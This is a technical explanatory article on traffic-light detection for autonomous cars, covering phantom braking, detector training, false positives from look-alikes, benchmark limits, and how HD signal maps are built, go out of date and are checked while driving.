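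In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 3.4 m/s², more than three times as hard as the gentle stop in Karlsruhe. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and the vehicles behind did not get close enough to hit them. NHTSA concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

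In its closing summary, NHTSA does not attribute the slowdowns to misperceived objects. Many complaints mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road, which suggests that the software may have mistaken shadows for obstacles, but NHTSA doesn't draw that conclusion. It also notes that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. That would fit a perception problem, since radar can help confirm that the road ahead is clear, but the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. Mistaking a shadow for an obstacle is also a different error from mistaking the moon for a signal, and the summary doesn't mention traffic lights or signs. The Model 3 that came to a complete stop for a billboard doesn't fit the pattern either, because the cars in NHTSA's case only slowed down.

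The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the braking happened. Complaints rose from 99 by the end of 2021 to 314 by the time the case opened, and NHTSA found that they tended to arrive around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, with three more in 2026 before the case closed. The updates may explain much of the drop, though owners may also have stopped reporting braking they had got used to.

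The absence of crashes is more informative. If an event has not occurred in n independent cases, 3/n is a rough upper limit on its rate, with 95% confidence. For 25,900 incidents, that gives at most one crash in about 8,600. The true rate is probably lower, since an owner is more likely to report a crash than a brief slowdown. This supports a low value for B, at least for moderate braking on a highway with a driver ready to cancel it. But a driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator, and may keep braking until the look-alike leaves its view.

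Harder braking has a worse record. In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded an investigation of Honda cars whose automatic emergency braking came on for no apparent reason. NHTSA (2024) listed 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. In January 2025 it opened a similar engineering analysis of about 295,000 other Hondas, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) describes the rapid slowing in those cars as "increasing the risk of a collision". These are allegations under investigation, and emergency braking responds to obstacles, not traffic lights. It is designed to brake hard at the last moment, whereas a car approaching a doubtful signal from 100 metres away can start slowing gently. That gives the driver behind time to respond, and if the signal turns out to be a look-alike, the car has lost a few seconds.

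## What a trained detector can and cannot tell apart

Before trained networks took over, most traffic light recognition began with a search for coloured blobs. Müller and Dietmayer (2018), in *Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection*, describe the usual method, in which hand-written rules pick out candidates by colour, brightness or shape, and a second stage checks each one. A typical program keeps the pixels whose colour falls within set limits for red, yellow or green, joins neighbouring pixels into blobs, and discards any blob of the wrong size or shape. Another popular version makes a grey copy of the image and a second grey copy with every small bright spot erased. It then subtracts the second copy from the first, which leaves only the small bright spots.

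These rules describe a lamp, so many other lamps satisfy them. *aUToLights* (2023), which presents a multi-camera recognition system, lists brake lights, stray reflections and pedestrian signals as sources of false positives for the older methods. The low moon would probably pass too, since it is round, yellow and brighter than the sky around it. A large stop sign on a nearby billboard would probably be too large to pass. A range of reds narrow enough to exclude brake lights would also exclude some real signals, because haze and exposure shift their colour.

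Colour rules are still useful once something else has found the signal. *AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of labelled driving scenes, used limits on hue, saturation and brightness to label the state of traffic lights that annotators had already marked.

### From image to boxes

A modern detector learns its rules from labelled images. Müller and Dietmayer, for example, trained a fairly typical network on 28,526 images from German cities.

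The network takes in an image of 2,048 by 512 pixels and passes it through layers of small filters, each layer working on the output of the one before. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations of these. The filters are learned in training, which adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on the labelled images.

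The network then starts with many candidate boxes at fixed places in the image and predicts how far to shift and stretch each one to fit a signal. Small signals need closely spaced candidates. To guarantee that some box covers a 5-pixel-wide signal well enough to count as a detection, the candidates can be at most 1.7 pixels apart. In the deeper layers, where the learned features are richest, the candidates were 8 to 32 pixels apart, so Müller and Dietmayer placed several in each grid cell.

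Each candidate also gets two numbers, *a* for "signal" and *b* for "background", which the network turns into a confidence score:

score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The score is 0.95 if *a* exceeds *b* by 3, and 0.993 if it exceeds *b* by 5. A separate output gives the colour, because detection became noticeably worse when the network chose between background and four signal states in a single step.

Several boxes that pass the confidence threshold usually fit the same signal, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it. Müller and Dietmayer compare boxes of all colours together at this stage, because otherwise the software could report one lamp as both a red signal and a green one.

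The YOLO family of detectors, which the Karlsruhe team uses, also predicts boxes and scores in a single pass. *Robust Traffic Light Detection Using Salience-Sensitive Loss* (Greer, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, 2023) uses a transformer, which learns where in the image to find relevant features.

### Why a look-alike can score high

Training minimises a quantity called the loss. In Müller and Dietmayer's network it has three parts, summed over the candidate boxes and divided by the number N that match a real signal:

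loss = (confidence loss + α × position loss + β × state loss) / N

The parts of the loss penalise confusing signals with background, misplacing a box and getting the colour wrong, and α and β set their relative weight. No part measures whether a light controls traffic. The labels reflect function, since an annotator who sees the moon doesn't draw a box around it. But the network receives only pixels, so it can learn a light's function only as far as it is visible in the image. A high score therefore means that a patch of the image resembles the labelled signals more than the background in the training images.

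If those images include no low yellow moon, the network has not been trained to tell one from a signal, but the formula still makes it divide its confidence between "signal" and "background". The student-built car in *Zeus* (2020) had a similar problem with real signals. Its detector had been trained only on red and green lights, and the colour it reported for a light that was off was close to random. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) gives the example of a detector trained on horses but not zebras, which may confidently report a zebra as a horse.

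Where the training images were taken also matters. Each sequence in the DriveU collection, on which Müller and Dietmayer trained, shows one junction, and at a junction a small red or yellow light is fairly likely to be a signal. A network trained only on junctions may greatly overestimate the chance that such a light on a motorway is a signal. The owners filmed the moon and the truck on highways, so this could partly explain those cases, but Tesla's training images are not public.

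At long range, the image may not contain enough detail to tell a signal from a look-alike. Müller and Dietmayer show small crops in which a signal looks the same as the rear light of a car, and they found many more potential false positives in window panes and trees. Training cannot teach a detector to separate two crops that are practically identical. Developers still want to detect signals this small, because the car needs time to brake. A 2023 survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues, *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a detector designed to find signals as small as 3 by 10 pixels.

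Giving the detector a third answer, "unknown", is more likely to help with a sofa on the road than with a photograph of a traffic light. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) provides this answer through an add-on that uses activity inside the network to estimate whether a box contains an object of any kind. The add-on needs only minutes of training on a few hundred images. But *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports that a measure of the network's uncertainty can fail when an unknown object closely resembles a known class, as a look-alike does.

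### Training on look-alikes

Developers can train the detector on its mistakes by running it on new images, collecting the objects it wrongly reports and adding them to the training set as background. These objects are called hard negatives. The Karlsruhe team similarly added images in which its model had made false detections, missed signals or misread them.

Most background is easy, such as sky and asphalt, and can drown out the few instructive cases. One solution is the focal loss, which Greer and colleagues use. It multiplies the loss for each box by

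(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer and γ controls how strongly the loss favours hard cases. Take γ = 2. A patch of road that the network calls background with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.0001. A brake lamp that it scores 0.9 as a signal has p = 0.1 and gets a weight of 0.81, or 8,100 times as much.

The best evidence that hard negatives work comes from general object detection. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) retrained detectors on objects that resembled the known classes but were labelled as background. For a YOLO model trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, false detections of unfamiliar objects fell by 91%. That figure covers all the model's classes, so the reduction for traffic lights alone could differ. They also found that up to 13% of the objects in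 the usual test sets for unfamiliar objects belonged to known classes, so a detector that correctly reported a car, for example, was marked as wrong.

Hard negatives should work for brake lamps, shop signs and lettering, which are common and look different from a signal at close range. They should also work for the moon if the developers collect enough moonlit drives. The truck carrying traffic lights is harder, because labelling its cargo as background would teach the network to reject objects identical to the ones it must detect, unless enough of the truck is in view to distinguish the two situations.

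### Housings, signs and surroundings

A detector can learn to recognize the whole housing, not just the lamp. The Karlsruhe annotators drew their boxes to fit the housing, which should help the network reject the moon, the sun and most brake lamps. This helps less at long range and at night, when a dark housing is hard to see against the sky. It doesn't help with look-alikes that also have housings, such as the truck's cargo, the London sculpture or a photograph of a signal on a billboard.

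Training a network to detect signs as well as traffic lights helps it tell a "signal ahead" warning sign from a real signal. NVIDIA's detection network finds traffic lights, signs and junctions, and a separate network sorts the signs into about 300 American and 200 European types, according to Rodriguez Hervas. A network with only the classes "signal" and "background" has to put the traffic light pictured on the warning sign in one of them, but this design also has the correct class, "sign". It should also recognise other signs with coloured discs. It would not have helped with the billboard that stopped a Tesla, because a picture of a stop sign looks like a stop sign. Rodriguez Hervas gives no error rates for these networks.

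A detector can also use a light's surroundings to identify it. The part of the image that can influence a given feature is called its receptive field. In Müller and Dietmayer's network, it grows from a few pixels across in the first layers to more than 1,300 in the last. The late layers can therefore relate a red spot to the car it is mounted on or the window that reflects it. They locate the spot less precisely, and recognising its colour needs little context, so the network combines early and late layers.

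Context should help a detector reject brake lamps, lit windows and perhaps signals on the back of a truck. It is less likely to help with the "signal ahead" sign or a sculpture on a roundabout, because real signals often stand in such places. A detector that has learned to associate signals with poles at junctions could also miss a portable one on a trailer at roadworks.

### Checking several images in a row

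Tracking links detections of the same object across successive images. *aUToLights* describes a common form, a "trial period" during which the software reports a new signal only after finding it in several images in a row. If errors are independent and a glint passes the threshold in one image out of ten, it will pass in three successive images once in 1,000 tries. In the Karlsruhe car, processing three images takes about a quarter of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.4 metres.

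The trial period should remove momentary reflections, but not the moon, a billboard or a flag, because these stay in view and the detector is likely to mistake them for traffic lights in image after image.

Tracking could also test whether an object grows in the image as the car approaches. In the Vitória camera, a traffic lamp 33 metres away, which looks as wide as the moon, grows from 4.5 to 6.4 pixels as the car drives 10 metres towards it, while the moon stays the same size. The brake lamps of a car travelling at the same speed, and the lights on the truck, hardly change either. This test would reject several look-alikes that pass the trial period, but not billboards or shop signs, which grow as a signal does. It would also fail at long range, because a lamp 100 metres away grows by less than a fifth of a pixel over the same 10 metres. Neither the trial period nor the Karlsruhe software's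 averaging of recent readings includes this test.

### The ATLAS images and road trial

Polley and colleagues built the ATLAS dataset because detectors trained on existing public datasets produced many false positives on structures that only slightly resembled traffic lights. The detectors also did badly in rain and with wide-angle cameras.

ATLAS contains 33,044 images with 72,998 bounding boxes in 25 classes, each a combination of colour and pictogram. The medium camera supplied 25,158 of the images, the telephoto 5,109 and the wide-angle 2,777. Moderate or heavy rain appears in 2,776 images. A model suggested the boxes, one person corrected them, and a second person reviewed the result. The annotators left signals for pedestrians, cyclists, trams and buses unlabelled, so a detector trained on these images learns to treat them as background.

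Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, or mAP. Lowering the confidence threshold traces a curve of precision against recall for each class. The area under that curve is the average precision for the class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. The mAP scores below use the same half-overlap rule as the Vitória tests. Polley and colleagues trained four detectors on DriveU alone and then on both collections.

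| Detector | DriveU test, trained on DriveU | DriveU test, trained on both | ATLAS test, trained on DriveU | ATLAS test, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| YOLOv9e | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv10x | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| YOLO11x | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Three smaller models, trained only on the two collections combined, scored between 0.69 and 0.72 on ATLAS. The choice of training images clearly mattered more than the choice of detector. Part of the gain must come from the ATLAS training and test images being taken with the same cameras. Polley and colleagues don't report how many false positives disappeared, so we can't tell from the scores whether the new images solved the problem with look-alikes.

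The road trial, in which the same team's car read 99.33% of signals correctly within 120 metres, measured something different from the mAP of 0.72. The mAP gives every class equal weight, even though one combination of colour and pictogram in ATLAS has only 20 labelled examples. It is also calculated from single images, many of which show signals a few pixels wide. On the road, the software averages recent readings and can rely on the clearest of several signals that show the same state. Each reading loses its influence over three seconds, and counts half as much if its pictogram disagrees with the map.

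The road trial in Karlsruhe doesn't show how often the detector mistakes look-alikes for traffic lights. The software ignores any detection that doesn't line up with a signal on the map, so mistaking a shop sign elsewhere for a traffic light would not have affected the result.

### Testing detectors on altered images

*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors by altering labelled images in ways that had a known effect on the correct answer. If the software adds rain to an image, the detector should still report the same signal positions and colours. If the software turns a red signal green, the detector should report green.

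Lu and colleagues applied twelve alterations to two American collections, LISA and Bosch, and tested four detectors. Four of the alterations imitate rain, snow, fog and lens flare, and three imitate overexposure, underexposure and motion blur. The other five change the signals by switching their colour, moving them, adding copies, rotating them or shrinking them. The detectors were scored with a stricter form of mAP, averaged over ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

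| Detector | LISA, original | LISA, altered | Bosch, original | Bosch, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.422 | 0.283 | 0.163 |
| YOLOX | 0.624 | 0.426 | 0.220 | 0.156 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.459 | 0.212 | 0.155 | 0.081 |
| SSD | 0.315 | 0.168 | 0.057 | 0.037 |

Altering the images lowered the detectors' score by an average of 39.8% of its original value. Rotation lowered it most (63.9%), followed by motion blur (63.5%) and fog (50.3%), while shrinking the signals lowered it least (17.1%). The drop from rotation suggests that the detectors had learned the usual arrangement of housing and lamps, not just the colour of a lamp. This would help them reject the moon but could make them miss a signal mounted sideways.

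In some images with altered weather or camera settings, the detectors mistook a car's rear lights for a signal. Blur and fog may cause this by hiding the details that distinguish the two. But Lu and colleagues do not count these errors separately from missed signals and wrong colours. They cite Tesla's moon incident as a reason for such testing, but none of their twelve alterations adds a moon, a billboard or any other look-alike.

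Retraining the detectors with some altered images added raised their scores on altered test images by 67.5% on average, while scores on the originals stayed about the same. A YOLOv5 model trained on all twelve alterations scored 0.608 on the altered LISA images, nearly its score on the originals. Real fog may be harder for the detectors, because the same software produced the fog for training and testing, and reviewers judged 27.9% of the altered images to be unnatural.

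### What benchmark scores leave out

No traffic-light benchmark appears to score look-alikes separately. In an October 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues compare five traffic-light image datasets: LISA, Bosch, DriveU, LAVA and ATLAS. The labels they list cover boxes, states, other signal attributes and relevance, but not objects that only resemble signals. They count suppressing false positives among the open problems. Research on road signs has gone slightly further. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026) uses a Chinese sign benchmark whose 2,000 test images include negative samples, though these aren't necessarily convincing look-alikes.

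A detector can have a high mAP and still mistake many look-alikes for signals. For example, a test might contain 100 signals of one class. The detector finds 90 of them with scores above 0.6, and also reports 1,000 shop signs with scores between 0.4 and 0.5. Its average precision is 0.90, the same as without the shop signs, because false detections that score below every correct one add nothing to the area under the precision-recall curve. If the developers set the threshold at 0.3 to detect distant signals earlier, only 90 of the 1,090 detections will be real signals, a precision of about 8%. Look-alikes that are missing from the test images can't affect the score either.

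Developers could expose this by publishing precision at the threshold the car uses, but few seem to do so. Only two of the roughly 45 systems in Pavlitska and colleagues' comparison have figures for both precision and recall. One found 94% of signals at a precision of 43%, so more than half of its detections were false.

Müller and Dietmayer use a more revealing measure, the share of signals missed at a given number of false positives per image. Their summary score averages this share at 0.1, 1 and 10 false positives per image. Even 0.1 is a lot for a car, because their detector processes ten images a second and would produce one false box every second. The count also does not separate brake lamps and shop signs from duplicate or badly placed boxes. It includes some real signals that face other traffic, because the annotators labelled those in only a small part of the collection.

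## What a map of signals records, how it is built and how it goes out of date

Surveyors making a signal map identify in advance which lights control traffic, so the car only has to find the signals they recorded. Without a map, a detector has to infer from a light's appearance and surroundings whether it controls traffic.

### What an entry contains

An ordinary street map usually shows a junction with signals as a single point, while a signal map has a separate entry for each signal.

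| What the entry records | Use to the car | On an ordinary street map |
|---|---|---|
| Position in three dimensions | Predicting where the signal will appear in the image | One point per junction, usually without height |
| Direction it faces | Ignoring signals turned towards other roads | Usually missing |
| Type, such as plain discs or a left arrow | Knowing which states it can show | Missing |
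| Lanes and movements it governs | Choosing the relevant signal | Missing |

Engineers call a map with this much detail a high-definition or HD map. *SceneEdited* (2025), a dataset for testing map updates, describes such maps as a stack of layers. A dense cloud of measured 3D points forms the base, and a real-time layer holds temporary events such as roadworks. Traffic lights belong to the semantic layer in between, along with crossings and lanes.

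The links between signals and lanes matter as much as the positions. *Continuous Verification and Safe Localization in Semantic High Definition Maps*, Pauls's doctoral thesis (Karlsruhe, 2024), describes how the open map format Lanelet2 stores these links. Mapmakers first enter physical objects such as road markings, signs and traffic lights. They then join pairs of lane borders into short sections of lane, and link each section to its stopping line and to all the signals that jointly control it. The planner can then look up which signals apply to the car's lane instead of working it out from the image.

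Pauls asks for positions accurate to within 10 cm relative to nearby objects, but only to within a metre in global coordinates. A metre is enough because the car locates itself by matching the map to the markings, poles and signs around it. If the map places the whole junction half a metre too far north, the signal is still in the right place relative to everything else there.

### Google's method of 2011

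Fairfield and Urmson described how Google built such a map from camera images. A survey car drives through junctions, recording images along with its own position and heading. Software then searches the images for red, yellow and green lamps and estimates how far away each one is from its apparent size, by turning the projection rule around:

distance = focal length in pixels × real size / size in pixels

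This estimate is rough. In the medium camera of the Karlsruhe research car, a 0.3-metre lamp 50 metres away is about 10 pixels wide, and a one-pixel error in that width shifts the estimate by about 5 metres. But the estimate is good enough for the software to work out which detections in successive images belong to the same signal. It can then calculate the signal's position much more precisely by triangulation.

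The survey shows roughly which way each signal faces, because a lamp that the camera can read as the car approaches must point towards the car. The software also proposes which lanes each signal governs, and people check the result.

Google mapped more than 4,000 traffic lights this way, and its cars used the map on thousands of drives through junctions. The automatic step missed 1% to 5% of the lights, which on a map of 4,000 leaves 40 to 200 for people to find and add by hand.

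A Stanford paper from the same year, *Traffic Light Mapping, Localization, and State Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used much the same method. Its software tracked each light through recorded video, turned the light's position in each image into a line of sight, and triangulated its location from those lines.

### A small triangulation

Suppose the survey car drives straight ahead and photographs the same signal from two points 20 metres apart. In the first image the signal lies 4.57 degrees to the right of the direction of travel, and in the second 7.59 degrees. The tangents of these angles, 0.080 and 0.133, are the signal's sideways distance from the car's path divided by its distance ahead of the car.

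Let x be the signal's distance ahead of the first camera position and y its distance to the right. The two sightings give

y = 0.080 × x

y = 0.133 × (x − 20)

The lines cross at x = 50 and y = 4, so the signal is 50 metres ahead of the first position and 4 metres to the right. If the line of sight to the signal in the first image also rises 0.07 metres for every metre ahead, the signal is 50 × 0.07 = 3.5 metres above the camera, or 5 metres above the road for a camera mounted at 1.5 metres.

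The accuracy of the calculated distance depends heavily on how far the car travels between the two images. If the second angle is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the distance is off by about 1 metre. If the car had taken the second image after only 5 metres, the same error would put the signal more than 7 metres too close, because the lines of sight would be almost parallel and a slight turn of one would move the crossing point a long way.

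With three or more images, measurement errors mean that the lines no longer meet at one point. The usual answer is least squares, which picks the point that fits all of them best. If c is the camera's position along the road at each sighting and t is the tangent of the angle, the software chooses the x and y that minimise the sum of

(y − t × (x − c))²

over all sightings. Suppose the second angle is still 0.1 degrees too large, and the car takes a third, accurate image at 35 metres. Least squares then gives x = 50.07 and y = 4.03. The extra image has cut the error in distance from about a metre to 7 cm, mostly because the car took it close to the signal and from a very different angle.

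### Look-alikes on the map

A false entry on the map stays until someone deletes it, while a false detection on the road may last only a few images. Until the entry is deleted, every car that uses the map will treat that spot as having a signal on every trip. Google's software began by looking for coloured lamps, so brake lamps and shop signs could also become candidates for the map.

Triangulation removes some look-alikes. The moon lies in the same direction from both camera positions, so the two lines of sight are parallel and never cross. The same is true of the rear lamps of a car that keeps a constant distance ahead, and of traffic lights on the back of a truck travelling at the survey car's speed.

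The rear lamp of a slower car is easier to mistake for a signal. Suppose the survey car covers 10 metres between images and the car in front covers 5, so that a rear lamp 1.5 metres to one side is 20, then 15, then 10 metres ahead. All three lines of sight meet at a point 40 metres ahead of the first camera position and 3 metres to the side, where there is nothing. If the rear lamp is half as wide as a signal's lamp, its apparent size also matches that of a signal at that point.

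This error can be detected from the height. If the camera is 1.8 metres above the road and the rear lamp 0.9 metres, the calculated point lies on the road surface. Hosseinyalmdary and Yilmaz (2016), in *Traffic Light Detection Using Conic Section Geometry*, accept a lamp only if it is between 3 and 10 metres above the ground. That rule would reject this point, but also any real signal mounted below 3 metres. A second survey drive would also help, since the other car will have gone.

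Triangulation and repeat drives don't remove look-alikes that stay put, such as shop signs, billboards or the traffic-light sculpture in London, because the software calculates their positions as accurately as those of real signals. A person has to find these when checking the map. That person can look at the whole street in several images and spend a minute on a doubtful case, whereas a car has a few seconds at most. The check also needs doing only once. If someone recognises the sculpture and deletes all 75 sets of lights, no car using the map has to identify them again.

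Human checkers also make mistakes, and a tired one may approve a shop sign that looks like a traffic light. An entry that was correct on the day of the survey can also become false later, for example when a crew takes away a portable signal at roadworks.

### Linking signals to lanes

Monninger, Weber and Staab (2023), in *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment*, describe working out by hand which lanes a signal governs as tedious, expensive and impossible to scale up. They instead derive the links from how traffic moves. A signal probably governs a lane if cars there regularly set off when it turns green, and probably doesn't if they often cross the stop line while it is red.

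Monninger and colleagues use a statistical test for this kind of rejection. Such a test might assume that one crossing in 200 happens on red because a driver breaks the law. If three of 20 cars in a lane cross while a particular signal is red, the chance of that many violations is only about one in 7,500, so it is far more likely that the signal belongs to another lane.

The method doesn't depend on where the signals hang, which helps at junctions with an unusual layout. It needs data from enough passing traffic, so it will be slow to identify the correct signal on a quiet side road. Where drivers may turn right on red, legal turns would also count as evidence against the correct signal unless the software excluded them.

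### Building from lidar or public data

Lidar measures distance directly, so data from a single moment can be enough to locate a signal. In Pauls' method, a trained network outlines each traffic light in the camera image. The software projects the lidar points into the same image, selects those that fall on the light and discards any from objects in front of or behind it. It fits a position and size to the remaining points, then tracks the light over the rest of the drive and takes a robust average, which limits the influence of bad measurements.

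Pauls reports detections at up to 180 metres and a map, made with no manual work, that is close in quality to one drawn by people. But a distant traffic light returns too few lidar points to show which way it faces, so the method leaves that direction out of the map, although the camera could probably supply it.

Using public data makes the survey unnecessary. OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, covers the whole world and marks many signals. Hosseinyalmdary and Yilmaz tried it on four scenes from a public collection of driving images. Their software took the mapped signals within 70 metres of the car, assumed a height for them and calculated where they should appear in the image.

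OpenStreetMap's data was not good enough to narrow the search for traffic lights. It had one point where the image showed several lights, and it gave no height or direction. In one of the four scenes, the signals were missing from the map. Hosseinyalmdary and Yilmaz ended up searching the whole image, and with a single camera their software reported many objects that were not traffic lights.

The missing height alone can cause a large error. In the medium Karlsruhe camera, a signal 30 metres away appears about 109 pixels from its expected place if the assumed height is wrong by 2 metres. Volunteers have added a great deal to the map since 2016, so it may have fewer gaps now. But even a complete map of junctions would only show that signals are coming up, not which of the lights ahead are signals.

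### How a signal map ages

A signal map goes out of date when a junction changes after the survey. Paul Tan's Automotive News (2026) reported, for example, that a junction with traffic lights on Jalan Ampang in Kuala Lumpur closed permanently on 1 July 2026. A map made in June would still list the signals. Road builders also replace signalled junctions with roundabouts and put signals at junctions that had none.

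A map entry can also give a traffic light's position correctly while the light is out of service. Maui Now's *Traffic signal on the Lahaina Bypass will be dark overnight on Friday* (2026) announced that a signal in Hawaii would be off from 8 p.m. on 23 October to 6 a.m. the next morning.

Temporary signals are a harder problem for a map made in advance. *How Do Temporary Traffic Lights Work?* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that workers set them up for construction or events. Workers may also remove them before any survey car comes past. The operator could add them to the map if the road authority or another car reported them in time, but otherwise the car has only its detector to find them.

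Roadworks have led driverless cars to make mistakes, although the reports don't show that old maps were to blame. In 2024 a Waymo car in Phoenix, confused by roadworks signs, drove in the wrong lane and ran a red light, according to heise's *Wrong-way driver*. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could drive at speed into motorway lanes closed for construction. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, this happened because cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Hogan reports that the November recall over manually controlled junctions also covered closed motorway lanes.

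### How fast the changes come

No one appears to have published a figure for how fast signal maps go out of date, even in 2025 or 2026. The available studies count changes to other parts of the road, and their results differ widely.

Pauls compared aerial photographs of 79 km of German motorway taken two to five years apart. On average, lane markings or guardrails changed along about 16% of the length each year, but the rate ranged from 4% on one motorway to 36% on another. Motorways have hardly any traffic lights, and repainting a line doesn't move a signal, so we can infer little about junctions from this figure.

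Pauls cites a more relevant study of city streets, in which Plachetka and colleagues checked a 2017 map against drives in 2019 over 127 km of urban road. They found no lasting changes, but temporary ones affected 8.8% of the length. By the rule of three used earlier for phantom braking, finding none in 127 km is compatible with up to one lasting change every 42 km over the two years. The rate could be higher if changes tend to cluster, as they do when a junction is rebuilt.

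Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, measured lasting changes in six American cities using cars from Argo AI, a driverless-car company that has since closed. They divided the streets into squares 30 metres wide and counted those where lanes or pedestrian crossings changed within five months. In Pittsburgh, 7 in 1,000 squares changed, compared with 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. At a steady pace, about 1.6% of squares would change each year in Pittsburgh and 0.2% in Palo Alto.

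Lambert and Hays also estimated that each square a car enters has about a 0.0055% chance, or one in 18,000, of no longer matching the car's map. If the car crosses a new square every 30 metres, it meets an outdated one about every 540 km. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 200 km a day, would meet about 370 a day. Lambert and Hays did not count signals, and they left temporary changes, which were far more frequent, for the car to detect itself.

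These results suggest that lasting changes on city streets are uncommon and that temporary ones are much more common. Signals could change more or less often than lanes, since a road authority can replace traffic lights and repaint lane markings at different times. If, for example, 1% of the signals on a map of 4,000 changed each year, the operator would have 40 entries to correct, or nearly one a week.

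### How operators update the map

When a road has changed enough, the driverless-vehicle company Nuro sends a vehicle to record the area again and then revises its map, according to *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models* (Bateman, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Bateman and colleagues compared Nuro's 2020 and 2023 maps to get a large set of real changes to study.

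The operator has to learn of a change before it can send anyone. Lambert and Hays point out that survey cars can't pass every junction often enough to catch every change, so the cars in service have to notice changes too. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls reliable detection of every local change an open problem. Until the new map arrives, the first cars to reach a changed junction have to cope with the old map.

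Pauls considers finished roadworks more dangerous than ongoing ones. During the work, beacons and warning signs show that the map may be wrong, but if a crew replaces the signals overnight and clears everything away, the first car in the morning gets no warning.

### Checking the map while driving

A car can compare the map with its surroundings as it drives, but finding no difference does not prove the map is correct, because something may be blocking the view. If a lorry hides the place where the map shows a signal, the car finds no difference, although the signal may have gone. Pauls therefore sorts map entries into confirmed, changed and unknown, and treats an entry as unknown until there is evidence either way.

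Evidence that a signal is still there comes from the detector. If the car detects a traffic light of about the right size close enough to the mapped position, this counts towards "confirmed". Evidence of a change comes from the lidar. The software works out which laser pulses should hit the mapped signal and checks how far they travelled:

- Pulses that stopped short hit something in front, so the signal may only be hidden.
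- Pulses that returned from the right distance hit something where the signal should be.
- Pulses that went further passed through the place where the signal should be, which suggests that it has gone.

A trained classifier turns these counts into a strength of evidence for "changed". The software then combines both kinds of evidence, using a rule from Dempster–Shafer theory, a form of probability that leaves room for not knowing. If the evidence for "confirmed" has strength c and the evidence for "changed" has strength d, then

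belief in confirmed = c × (1 − d) / (1 − c × d)

belief in changed = d × (1 − c) / (1 − c × d)

and the remainder stays unknown. Suppose workers have removed a signal, but the detector mistakes a shop sign behind it for the missing light, giving c = 0.6. Laser pulses pass through the empty spot, giving d = 0.9. The belief in "changed" is then 0.78 and in "confirmed" 0.13, with 0.09 left unknown.

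The software repeats this over successive measurements, so consistent evidence builds up. If each measurement gives "confirmed" a strength of 0.7 and nothing contradicts it, the unknown part shrinks to 0.3 after one measurement, 0.09 after two and about 0.000006 after ten. This calculation assumes that the measurements are independent. Pauls computes each one from scratch to make them more independent, but a misleading view can still last for several measurements.

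### How well the check works

Pauls tested the check on four drives. The table shows the share of visible traffic lights and signs that the software had confirmed by the time the car was 50 or 15 metres away.

| Belief required | Traffic lights, 50 m | Traffic lights, 15 m | Signs, 50 m | Signs, 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.9% | 96.4% | 86.8% | 97.8% |
| 99.9% | 77.6% | 95.9% | 82.5% | 96.6% |
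| 99.999% | 72.8% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 95.2% |

At the strictest level, more than a quarter of the visible traffic lights were still unconfirmed at 50 metres. The test map did not record which lights were relevant to the car, so many of these may have faced other roads. Pauls also reports that a traffic light was typically confirmed with high certainty at 64 metres.

Pauls treats 50 metres as a comfortable stopping distance in town. Stopping in that distance from 50 km/h takes moderate braking of 1.9 m/s², about twice as hard as the gentle stop described earlier. From 70 km/h it takes 3.8 m/s², more than the 3 m/s² that Pauls considers comfortable. At 70 km/h or more, the car would need confirmation at least 63 metres away to stop comfortably.

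To test whether the software would confirm a signal that was no longer there, Pauls moved at least 15% of the map's entries by 1 to 5 metres, along with any close neighbours. Across more than 1,000 such changes, the software never came close to confirming an outdated entry, and the highest belief it assigned to one was 0.006%. By the rule of three, the true failure rate for changes of this kind is probably below 0.3%, though the rule assumes independent cases, and entries that moved together are not independent.

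By the end of the drives, the software had marked 98.3% of the changed traffic lights as changed, and 95.7% of its reports of a change were right. The share of correct reports would be lower on a real map, because far fewer entries would be out of date. The results imply that the software wrongly marked about 0.8% of the unchanged lights as changed. On a map of 1,000 lights with 10 real changes, it would find nearly all 10 but also raise about 8 false alarms. That is manageable if a person reviews the reports, but less so if the car stops trusting an entry whenever the software reports a change.

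Simulated changes may also be easier to detect than real ones. Lambert and Hays trained networks to notice changed lanes and crossings, and the best of these averaged 84% accuracy on simulated changes but only 72% on real ones, where guessing would score 50%. Bateman and colleagues also found a substantial gap when they trained networks on artificial errors and tested them on Nuro's real changes. Pauls' method relies less on training, because a laser pulse passes through an empty spot regardless of why the signal is missing. Pauls drove with a three-year-old map and found that the software handled most changes well, but gives only examples because there was no complete record of changes to score it against.

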